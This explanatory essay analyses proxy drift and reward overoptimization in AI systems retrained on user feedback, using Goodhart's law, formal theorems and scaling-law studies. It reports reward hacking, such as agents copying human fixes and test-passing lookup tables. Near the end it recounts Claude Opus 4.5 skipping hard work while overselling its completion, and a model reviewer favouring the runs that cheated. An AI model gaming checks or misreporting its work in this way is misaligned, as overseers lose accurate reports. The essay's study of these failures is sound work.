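# How AI systems that learn from feedback in use drift toward what is easy to measure

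## How AI systems in use revise themselves from feedback

Many AI systems keep changing after release. For example, developers may retrain a chat assistant on conversations its users have rated, a coding agent may write notes during one job and read them before the next, or an automated process may rewrite an agent's instructions until the agent passes more tests. Self-revision is any lasting change that feedback causes in a system in use. The change may be to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its memory, its instructions or the software around it, with or without a person's approval.

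A user can give a thumbs-up with one click within seconds, but evidence that an answer was true, or that acting on it helped the user, may take months to arrive or never arrive. Revisions that rely on the feedback that is quick and easy to collect can improve a system on every metric its developers track while making it worse at something they need it to do. This process is proxy drift, and it arises from practices that companies now ordinarily use to improve their products.

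### The revision loop

An AI system that learns from feedback in use is revised in a loop: the system acts, something observable happens, software turns that event into a signal, the signal changes the system, and the changed system acts again. Suppose a customer asks a travel assistant for a flight to Lisbon, the assistant books one, and the customer types "thanks, perfect". Logging software records the message as a point in the assistant's favour. The message is now a feedback signal, an observable event that the revision process treats as evidence of good or bad work. A monthly training run makes replies like the assistant's more likely, and the retrained assistant then serves thousands of other customers, whose reactions feed the next run. Each version of the system therefore helps produce the evidence used to revise it, which does not happen when developers train a system once on a fixed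 collection of examples.

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, write one turn of the loop as

$$\Pi_{j+1} = f(\Pi_j, \tau_j, r_j)$$

where $\Pi_j$ is the whole system at turn $j$ (model, context, tools and the control flow that joins them), $\tau_j$ is the record of what it did and observed on a task, $r_j$ is the feedback, and $f$ is the revision process. The change has to persist. An assistant that shortens one reply because the customer asked for brevity has not revised itself; one that saves the note "this customer likes short replies" has. The survey's definition also asks for some self-initiated learning, which would leave out a chat assistant that engineers retrain on a schedule. Self-revision takes in both.

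Gao and colleagues judge a revision process by the total utility that the successive systems achieve, and they allow a developer to derive that utility from the feedback itself. This does no harm when the feedback is complete and correct. When it is incomplete or wrong, using the same feedback to revise and score a system hides any drift.

### Where the change is kept, and who approves it

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, sort the methods by whether they modify the model's weights or the scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. Changes to the weights consolidate gains across many tasks, while changes to the scaffold are typically faster and easier to reverse. The scaffold includes both text that the model reads and software that runs around it, and separating the two helps when asking who checks a change.

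The fullest public account of how a company updates a model's weights from feedback is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes fifteen versions of the model behind the AI characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each new version, the team gathered conversations from trained annotators and, after the public launch, from live traffic. It trained models to predict which replies people would prefer, used the predictions to train the new version, and then tested that version on randomly chosen users for seven days. Every model had to pass automated evaluation and a review by red-teamers, people who try to provoke harmful output, before it went into production. OpenAI described a similar procedure for ChatGPT in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company runs tests on fixed sets of questions, hands-on trials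 by internal experts, safety evaluations and a small trial on live users, and then staff decide whether to release the model. Cursor, which makes a code editor, relies more on tests. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company can ship new weights for its coding agent every five hours, provided that its test suites show no significant regression.

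Prompts and memories are easier to change than a model's weights. In the OpenAI tutorial *Self-Evolving Agents*, Kwatra, Maguranis and colleagues (2025) build an agent that summarises sections of a drug company's regulatory filing. Automated graders score each summary, and if the combined score misses a target such as 0.8, the system writes a new prompt and tries again until one passes or the attempts run out. A prompt that passes replaces the old one, and engineers get an alert only if none passes. Memories often receive even less scrutiny, since the agent itself may write a note in one session and read it in the next. The thesis *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026) concerns agents that meet each task once and must carry reusable experience forward without any change to their weights. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025)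 found that an agent's safety behaviour can degrade as its memories accumulate, one of several unintended effects that they call misevolution.

Revisions to the surrounding software look more like ordinary programming. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* (2026) describes a process that turns comments on an agent's work into reusable tests, ranks possible changes to the agent's instructions, tools and validation checks, and hands the list to a coding agent. A developer can read every change before merging it or let the workflow merge and deploy changes automatically. OpenAI treats review as the usual starting point and expects more automation as trust in the tests grows. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) mathematically defines an acceptance gate, the check that decides whether to keep a proposed revision. To pass, the new code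 must run and must not lower results on held-out tests, whose cases and results are never used to produce the revisions being tested. Shah and Kathrotia also keep the grading scripts in read-only storage so that the agent cannot edit them.

Where a system stores a change does not determine who approves it. Cursor can deploy new model weights based on test results, while in another system a one-line edit to a tool may have to wait for a developer's approval.

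### Rewards, policies and reward models

Much of the retraining of weights uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. Training adjusts the system's policy, which is its rule for choosing outputs or actions.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give an unusually clean example. Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Suppose the company wants a suggestion to appear only if its chance of acceptance is at least 25%. It can assign a reward of 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one and 0 to showing nothing. If $p$ is the chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion earns on average

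$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so training pushes the policy toward showing the likely suggestion and withholding the unlikely one. Nobody has to write the 25% rule into the model. Using a more elaborate reward on the same principle, Cursor obtained a version that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. The correctness of the code enters this simplified formula only so far as programmers notice it before they press the key.

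Many training methods use an output's advantage, which is how much better it scored than the outputs it is compared with. Suppose the travel assistant drafts four replies to one request, and they score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. Subtracting the mean of 0.6 gives advantages of 0.3, 0.1, 0 and −0.4. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely. The reply that scored 0.6 is not reinforced here, but it would have been if the other replies had scored lower.

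People rate only a small share of outputs, and training needs a score for every one it tries. Developers therefore train a reward model, a model that predicts human preferences or reactions and whose score then stands in for them. At Meta, annotators chose between two replies, and the team trained its main reward model to minimise

$$-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

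where $r_c$ is the score of the chosen reply and $r_r$ that of the rejected one. The quantity $\sigma(r_c - r_r)$ is the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the chosen reply: 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if they differ by 1, 88% if they differ by 2. Nie and colleagues also trained smaller models to predict what users would do next, such as continuing the conversation within ten minutes, reacting with a thumbs-up or leaving written criticism. They kept only the predictions of continuing and of a thumbs-up, as aids in selecting training examples.

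The developers wanted to raise engagement, but they measured it across groups of users over a week, and training cannot work back from that statistic to the wording of a single reply. They instead trained the model to write replies that score well on a prediction of annotators' preferences, which stand in for engagement. Engagement is itself an imperfect measure of whether a conversation helped anyone.

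### Proxies and true constraints

A proxy is a measurable quantity that developers use in place of what they want, such as whether the customer said thanks. A true constraint is a requirement that the system is meant to meet whether or not anything measures it. For the travel assistant, one true constraint is that the booking is valid, which means, for example, that the name on the ticket matches the passport and the connection is long enough to make. A customer who types "thanks" has usually glanced at a confirmation message without checking either of these details.

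Proxy and constraint can agree for a long time, since most bookings that earn thanks are also good bookings. But if a cheerful instant confirmation earns more thanks than a request for passport details, retraining will favour the instant confirmation. Suppose that at launch customers thank the assistant for 60% of bookings and 97% of bookings are valid, and that after six retrainings the figures are 75% and 92%. This is an example of proxy drift, in which the proxy holds or improves over successive revisions while compliance with the true constraint falls, because of how the developers collected or used the feedback. If validity had fallen because an airline changed its rules overnight, it would not be proxy drift, even if the figures were the same.

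The engineers may well have foreseen the problem and set the training process to count a report of an invalid booking five times as heavily as a thank-you. But out of 100 bookings, 60 bring a thank-you and perhaps one brings a report, because the other customers with bad tickets have not travelled yet or complain to the airline. The thank-yous then have a total weight of 60 and the report a weight of 5, so thank-yous have twelve times as much influence on the update. A signal's effective weight is its actual influence on an update, as distinct from the weight its designers assigned. It is a measurable version of the looser idea of salience. The effective and assigned weights differ here because of coverage, the share of interactions in which a given signal arrives.

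### Why drift is to be expected

The argument that systems of this kind will tend to drift has four premises.

1. Revisions follow the signals that the revision process receives.
2. Signals differ in coverage, in delay and in how easily an output can satisfy them.
3. Those differences do not track the importance of what the signals measure.
4. An output can satisfy the easy signals without meeting the true constraint.

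If all four conditions hold, revisions push the system most strongly toward whatever is common, quick and easy to satisfy, and nothing in the feedback loop preserves the constraint. Drift should then be expected unless something opposes it, though not every such system will necessarily drift. Training can favour an output that pleases customers but breaks the constraint only if the system tries such an output and it scores better than those that respect the constraint.

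When training computes updates from rewards, a system's revisions follow its feedback signals almost by definition. OpenAI likewise says that ChatGPT's behaviour is shaped by the set of reward signals and their relative weighting. This no longer holds if something other than feedback also determines the outcome, such as a rule in code that blocks any ticket whose name does not match the passport, even if many customers would have said thanks for it. Human approval is an exception only if the approver considers something besides the scores that produced the revision.

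The unevenness of feedback signals is well documented. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. Across some 36,000 turns, the developers rated about 200 replies (0.6%) with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Software that classified the sentiment of their follow-up messages found a usable signal on roughly 8% of turns, nearly all of it negative. Earlier work reviewed in *Feedback by Design* (2026) also found user comments to be noisy, sparse and mostly crude acceptance or rejection. Signals also differ in how soon they arrive. After the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025, OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A chess program is close to an exception, with signals that are about equally frequent, equally fast and equally easy to collect,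 because every game ends in a result and the result is what the player is after.

It is harder to measure whether more important mistakes get more feedback. The premise that they don't rests more on how feedback arises than on any count. Nam and colleagues attribute the scarcity of ratings to users' reluctance to interrupt their work, which has little to do with how serious a mistake is. A curt reply irritates a customer immediately, but the customer discovers a missing visa only at the airport. The premise is false in domains where the worst failures are also the most obvious, as when a program will not compile. Developers can also make it false by paying experts to check a random sample of bookings before departure.

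Kwatra and colleagues' tutorial, which aims to produce an accurate regulatory document, shows how an output can score well on easily measured signals without being accurate. One grader gives full marks to any summary of 80 to 120 words. Another counts how many of the chemical names in the source reappear in the summary, so a summary that names every compound but gets every quantity wrong scores 1. A third measures the similarity of the two texts, and only the fourth, a language model with a scoring guide, checks for technical errors. If a developer averaged the four scores, a summary with 1, 1, 0.95 and 0.35 would reach 0.825 and clear a target of 0.8, although 0.35 from the language model means missing information or inaccuracies. Each grader also has its own pass mark, and a developer who required a pass from all four would reject that summary.

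Users also make mistakes as graders. Nam and colleagues note that a developer may be satisfied with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong. Some feedback signals can be satisfied only by meeting the actual requirement, as when a program accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid. For ordinary products, Jackson and colleagues at Cursor write that if the reward truly captures what users want, optimizing for it leads to a better model by definition. That is correct, but it doesn't establish how often a reward built from clicks and kept edits captures what users want.

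### Changes and failures that are not drift

Forgetting, in which training on new material erodes abilities that the material does not exercise, can produce the same pair of curves as drift. Meta's character model won 46.2% of human comparisons against OpenAI's GPT-4o in its seventh version, up from 37.4% in its third. But it scored 50.5% on MATH, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, against 68.0% for the Llama model it started from, and 66.6% on a set of short programming tasks, against 86.0%. These lower scores look more like forgetting than drift. Most of the benchmark scores held steady or rose between the second version and the seventh, so the loss does not seem to have grown with each revision, and the team had mixed older Llama training data into each round to limit it. One way to tell forgetting from drift is to ask what would have happened if a perfect judge had scored the same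 conversations. The character model's mathematics would probably have faded anyway, because social chat seldom calls for it, whereas the travel assistant's invalid bookings would have become rarer, because the judge would have marked them down.

Users' tastes can change as well. Nie and colleagues tested a reward model from September 2024 on later batches of annotators' choices. Its accuracy on finished conversations fell from 72.5% on the September batch to 57.5% on the late December one. On live, turn-by-turn chats it fell from 60.8% to 51.3%, where guessing would give 50%. They attribute the near-random results on live chats to a shift in the data or a harder task, and the replies being compared had probably changed too, so the declines are not clear evidence that tastes changed. The possibility still matters for the definition of drift, because an assistant is right to follow a change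 in what people want. If travellers come to prefer trains, the assistant should start to offer trains, but a ticket in the wrong name is invalid whatever they prefer.

An assistant whose owner told it on its first day to favour a partner's hotels, and has never revised it, may serve customers badly for years without drifting, since its compliance was low at the start and stays low. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deliberately separates the question of whether a model has changed from whether its goal was good. The same AI judge rates a model before and after a change, so the judge's own biases cancel. With 30 questions per dimension, the method can detect a shift as small as about 3 percentage points if the model scored close to the maximum beforehand. If such a method compared the hotel assistant on two dates, it would correctly find no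 change, but it would not assess whether favouring the partner's hotels was a good goal.

A proxy can also stay accurate while the system changes, in which case rising scores reflect real improvement. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a method that aims to keep the proxy accurate. Every few hundred training steps, the researchers sample new outputs from the current policy, have an expert model grade them, and refit the reward model to those grades. The scores are then as reliable as the expert model's judgement, and refitting cannot reveal errors that the expert model shares.

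An accurate measure can become less accurate if it isn't updated. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) compares a fixed reward predictor with one that the researchers updated during training. They carried out four proposed changes in each of 60 held-out situations and compared the predicted rewards with the real ones. The two predictors were about equally good early in training, but the fixed one became less reliable as the model making the proposals changed. A proxy's accuracy depends on the policy it is scoring, so a check made at launch is weak evidence that the proxy is still accurate after the policy has been revised several times.

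### Reward hacking and sycophancy

Reward hacking is scoring well in ways the designers did not intend. In coding examples that Shah and Kathrotia collected, agents look up the human programmer's fix in a project's version history, and automated searches arrive at lookup tables that pass every visible test but fail on hidden inputs. A hack can happen in a single attempt, before release and without any revision. It becomes proxy drift when revisions preserve it and compliance falls from one version to the next. Drift can also happen without a hack, as when a travel assistant asks for passport details a little less often each month because its customers never rewarded the question.

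Sycophancy is agreeing with people in order to please them, and it can go well beyond flattery. OpenAI lists validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions among its forms. Sycophancy is a behaviour, while drift is a process, so a model can be sycophantic at release because the people who rated its training answers liked agreement. If later revisions depend on user approval, any drift is likely to be toward sycophancy, making the model less accurate or less candid. A coding agent revised only on test results would instead drift toward code that passes the tests.

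## When pursuing a measurable proxy harms the true goal

Every proxy leaves something out, often without harm. Suppose a travel assistant's developers reward it only for payments that go through. It still learns to copy card numbers correctly, because a payment with a wrong number fails. But it may not learn to leave enough time between flights, because a payment can go through for an itinerary that strands the customer. An omission is dangerous when the system can raise the proxy by reducing the omitted quality, and the danger usually grows as less of that quality remains.

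### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." (revisited in Goodhart 2006). Most people know a later version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The original concerns a pattern that people observed before they tried to exploit it. For example, most customers who thank the travel assistant in its first month have valid tickets, but nobody has yet trained it to earn thanks.

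Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways the relationship between a proxy and its goal can break down. In the mildest, which they call regressional, the proxy is the goal plus random error, so choosing the highest scores also means choosing large errors. *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 work on the theory of agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall candidates play better on average, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best player.

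Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the size of the disappointment. If the true quality $X$ and the error $Z$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, an output whose proxy score is $\hat{x}$ has an expected true quality of

$$\hat{x}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, a reply that scores 4 is worth 2 on average and a reply that scores 6 is worth 3. The proxy overstates the value of both replies, but a higher score still means a better reply on average, and a developer who knows the variances can scale the scores down.

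That reassurance depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also treats the proxy as the sum of the true goal and an error, but analyses other distributions. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than huge successes, then among the top-scoring options, those with higher scores tend to have lower true quality. A grader that is always slightly wrong is therefore safer to optimise against than one that is usually exact but occasionally gives a mark that is far too high.

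In the extremal variant, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not outside it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were better. The model learns to score longer answers higher, and a policy trained against it writes answers far longer than any in the data. The researchers had seen this in other experiments.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises a measure without changing what made it informative. A teacher can alter grades without improving anyone's learning, and a travel assistant that ends every message with "reply 'thanks' to confirm" can get more thanks without making better bookings. In the adversarial variant, another party with different goals exploits the measure. The standard example is the story of a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. A hotel that gave guests a voucher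 for thanking the assistant would similarly corrupt the assistant's feedback.

### A budget split between two qualities

An error-free proxy can also do harm if it counts only one of two things that draw on the same resource. Suppose the assistant has 10 units of attention for each booking. It spends $x$ on a quick, pleasant reply, which the developers measure, and $y$ on checking the ticket, which they do not. The true value of the booking is $\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}$. The last column of the table gives the value to a different customer, for whom a unit of pleasantness is always worth two units of checking.

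| Measured $x$ (the proxy) | Unmeasured $y$ | True value $\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}$ | True value $2x+y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 15 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 | 18 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 20 |

With the square roots, pursuing the proxy helps at first. At $x=2$, more pleasantness adds about 0.35 per unit and more checking about 0.18, so the assistant should shift attention toward pleasantness. The two rates are equal at $x=5$. At $x=9$, more pleasantness adds 0.17 per unit, while more checking would add 0.5. Most of the loss comes after $x=8$, since the total value falls by 0.23 from $x=5$ to $x=8$ and by 1.08 from $x=8$ to $x=10$. A team that audited the assistant at $x=5$ would find real improvement and might conclude that the proxy was sound.

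For the customer who values $2x+y$, increasing $x$ never hurts, because each unit moved from $y$ to $x$ loses 1 and gains 2, even as checking falls to zero. This is true only because the developers measured $x$, which this customer values more. If they had measured $y$ instead, moving from $x=2$ to $x=0$ would have cut the true value from 12 to 10, with every step lowering it.

Real requirements tend to be more like the square roots than the straight line. For example, a pleasant reply cannot make up for a ticket the airline refuses.

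### The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, which together form a state $s$, and each attribute $s_i$ has a lower bound $b_i$. True utility $U(s)$ is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. A state is feasible only if $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses up some of a shared resource. The person gives a machine a proxy utility that is continuous and strictly increasing but covers only $J<L$ of the attributes. The machine then moves through feasible states toward the highest proxy utility it can reach.

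They show that if the state settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lower bound. If an omitted attribute were still above its bound, the machine could lower it slightly and spend the freed resource on a measured attribute to raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum. This happens in both columns of the table, but it does no harm in the $2x+y$ column.

Their main theorem gives the conditions for harm. They call optimisation $u$-costly if driving the proxy to its limit eventually leaves true utility at $u$ or lower. The theorem is that the set

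$$\{\,s : C(s)\le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s)\ge u\,\}$$

is compact for every number $u$ if and only if, for every $u$, every proxy of the kind described and every omitted attribute $k$, there is a threshold $B$ such that optimisation is $u$-costly whenever $b_k<B$.

A compact set here is one that is closed and bounded. Continuity already makes this set closed, so the condition only requires it to be bounded. This means that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually exceed the resource limit or push true utility below $u$. The set can include states below the lower bounds $b_i$, which affect only the threshold. If true utility is $2x+y$, the condition fails, because one could keep raising $x$ and lowering $y$ by equal amounts forever, increasing true utility without exceeding the budget.

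Diminishing returns are enough to make the condition hold. More exactly, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make three assumptions. First, $U$ and $C$ are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute. Second, each extra unit of any attribute uses at least some fixed positive amount of the resource. Third, as an attribute grows, the utility gained per unit of resource, which they call the attribute's sensitivity, never rises and tends to zero.

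The paper's example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best feed gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. Suppose a feed starts with 7 each for diversity and well-being and 1 each for revenue and engagement, a total of 16. Optimising only revenue and engagement raises each of them to about 7.1 and reduces the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1. In the paper's own run, true utility rose, levelled off and then fell below its starting level, whichever two attributes the proxy covered.

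The theorem assumes that the proxy stays fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if people regularly replace it with one covering the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity, each round can improve true utility. This result requires the machine to waste no resources and to change the world slowly relative to how often people revise the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that proxy gains raise true utility if the machine can hold every omitted attribute constant.

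### Neth's objection and two other conditions

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the proofs but argues that compactness is the wrong explanation of why proxies fail. One problem is that compactness is too weak, since it guarantees harm only if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Neth considers two features, $x$ and $y$, each at least zero, with true utility $x+y$ and a resource limit of $2^x+2^y\le 20$. Compactness holds, but a machine that starts at $x=y=2$ and maximises $x$ alone finishes near $x=4.25$, $y=0$. True utility rises from 4 to about 4.25 because the lower bound keeps $y$ from falling far enough to outweigh the gain in $x$.

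Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a minimum. When $u$ is below that minimum, every state within the resource limit belongs to the set, including states with arbitrarily low attributes, so the set is unbounded. But a proxy can do damage even when the damage has a limit, as in the square-root example, where the true value cannot go below zero.

Neth proposes two conditions in its place:

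- Minimal Balance holds if, in every feasible state where true utility is at its maximum, at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound.
- Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is above its lower bound in the starting state, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its lower bound is worse than the starting state.

Fully optimising a proxy drives all omitted features to their lower bounds. Under Minimal Balance, the result is therefore worse than the best feasible state, and under Actual Balance it is also worse than doing nothing. The square-root example satisfies both conditions when it starts at $x=2$, $y=8$, because the best split leaves 5 for checking and no split without checking is worth more than 3.16. If the assistant instead started at $x=2$, $y=1$ with seven units idle, its true value would be only 2.41. Minimal Balance would still hold, but Actual Balance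 would fail because even neglecting checking entirely would be an improvement.

These conditions explain the harm better, and people can judge more easily whether they hold. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, not a numerical scale. It very plausibly holds for the travel assistant, where 97% of bookings are valid at launch and no amount of gratitude would compensate for a service that sold only invalid tickets.

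Neth also measures the loss. In the square-root example, maximising $x$ leaves true utility 1.31 below its best possible value and 1.08 below where it started. Finding and pursuing the true goal is therefore worthwhile if doing so reduces utility by no more than 1.31. A company could reason the same way about how much to spend on expert checks, although it would have to estimate the loss without being able to measure true utility directly.

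Replacing the proxy from time to time runs into the same difficulty. To choose the most sensitive attributes, people must be able to measure any attribute that might become important and know how much it contributes. If they could do that, they would hardly have needed a proxy. Neth prefers the more modest rule of stopping when things get worse and looking for a better proxy, but he concedes that people may notice the decline late or misjudge its cause.

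These results all describe the end of the process, but none of them shows when it is reached. A company that stops retraining at $x=5$ gets the benefit of the proxy without the harm.

### Why weak rewards can be best

Economists have studied a version of this problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not cover.

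In the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks and the employer can measure only one. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a reward $\alpha$ for each unit of measured output. When the worker does not mind risk and puts some effort into both tasks, the best reward is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task and on the unmeasured one. The fraction, which comes from the second derivatives of the worker's cost of effort, is the amount of unmeasured effort that the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. Suppose it is 0.6 and $B_1$ is 1. If $B_2$ is also 1, the best reward is 0.4, well below the full value of the measured work. If $B_2$ is 2, the formula gives −0.2, so the employer would do best to discourage the measured task. Where a worker can lower measured output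 at no cost, a negative reward is useless and the best choice is no reward at all.

Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a starker result in a model where a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful. Work done without any care is worth nothing. How hard the builder finds the work depends only on total effort, and the builder is willing to do a certain amount without a bonus. Under these assumptions, the best linear contract is a fixed wage, because any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads the builder to put all their effort into punctuality.

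The assumption that effort on one task displaces effort on another applies to a trained system when two behaviours compete for something limited, such as reply length, tool calls or a customer's patience. It does not apply when the same improvement helps both the proxy and the true goal. For example, a model that learns the airlines' rules better may earn more thanks and also issue more valid tickets.

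The assumption that a worker will do some work willingly without reward applies only partly to models. Earlier training gives a model useful habits, such as asking for passport details, and it keeps them for a while without new reward. But a model can lose a habit if repeated updates favour replies without it, whereas the economists' worker will divide unrewarded effort however the employer asks. Risk aversion has no obvious counterpart in ordinary training, but the result about the builder does not depend on it.

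The advice to keep rewards weak needs the most adjustment when applied to AI training. A worker weighs the reward against the effort, so a smaller reward changes their behavior less. If a reward is the only thing driving a model's training, halving it makes the model change roughly half as fast, but it still ends up in the same place. Weakening the reward changes where the model ends up only if something else pulls in the other direction, such as a penalty for moving away from the original model. Developers can also stop training early, but they need to know roughly when performance on the true goal peaks.

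### What happens when a policy trains against a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton located that peak experimentally in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and called them gold scores. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those pairs. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

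They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-$n$, in which a model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. They measured how far each policy had moved by its KL divergence, a standard measure of how much its output probabilities differ from those of the original model. With $d$ as the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

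where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each setup (this $\alpha$ is unrelated to the worker's reward). With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the best-of-$n$ gold score climbs to 1 at $d=2$, which takes about 150 answers per prompt, and returns to zero at $d=4$. The proxy score goes on rising. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then confirmed its prediction up to $n=60{,}000$.

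Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no improvement. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalizing KL divergence worked much like stopping early. It did not raise the gold score attainable at a given divergence, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings. They attributed the decline in gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, since ordinary random error would have left the score rising.

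Their experiment used a fixed proxy, whereas companies often collect new preferences and refit it. Assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant and that distances add up across rounds, they calculated that dividing the training into $k$ rounds, each with a fresh reward model, would add $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score, but they did not test this. Refitting would also not close any gap between the judgements people give and what those people need. The experiment had no such gap because it defined the gold model's judgement as correct.

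*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the result to methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula from reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of gold scores, so dropping the reward model does not prevent overoptimization. Correcting for answer length did not prevent it either and may have made it worse.

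Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their theoretical model, $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ can improve the true reward by no more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers and $p$ is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original model cannot raise this ceiling; only more data can, and it does so very slowly. When Aouad and colleagues increased the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the quantity $\sqrt{\log M}$ rose by only about 40%. The peak gold scores followed that quantity closely. For their smallest proxy model it explained 99.2% of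 the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line in $M$, and the pattern persisted when they added noise that changed a third of the labels.

A company that keeps optimising against the same feedback therefore reaches a limit that more training cannot lift. True reward need not fall after that, since it would only level off with a proxy that made perfect use of the data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed a decline because their imperfect proxies kept giving high scores to unfamiliar answers. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, and they assumed that nobody chose the comparisons based on earlier results. A product that gathers feedback on its own latest version breaks that assumption.

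### Where work is hard to check

If training favours whatever a grader can see, AI systems should do worst on work whose quality is hard to see. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes this pattern. The author found that models oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they had not, mostly on large or difficult tasks, tasks outside routine software engineering and tasks that a program could not easily check. The author thinks the models were improving faster at making their output look good than at making it good.

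In one case, a Redwood Research author asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a research paper and run some further tests. The model often skipped substantial parts without saying so in its report, and these tended to be harder parts that a program could not easily check. When the author asked such a model whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically answered at once that it had not. Having another copy of the model review the work helped, but the reviewer sometimes gave a more favorable judgment to runs in which the model had cheated and accomplished less. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton set adversarial Goodhart aside because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy. A report that misleads its reviewer is much closer to adversarial Goodhart, although the Redwood author doubts that the models intended to deceive.

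The essay is one person's account, informed by conversations with others, and it gives no rates or controlled comparison. It mostly concerns Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, and the author used them on unusually hard tasks with little supervision. Tasks that are hard to check are often hard to do, so some of the failures may reflect limited ability. The author suspects that badly graded reinforcement learning is the main cause but did not test this. The essay gives a 70% chance that the behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, but its author expects it to persist where even experts disagree about what good work is.

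The essay is even weaker evidence of proxy drift. Drift requires compliance to fall over successive revisions, but the essay reports that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than Opus 4.5 at finishing what it was told to do.

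## How an update shifts weight from one signal to another

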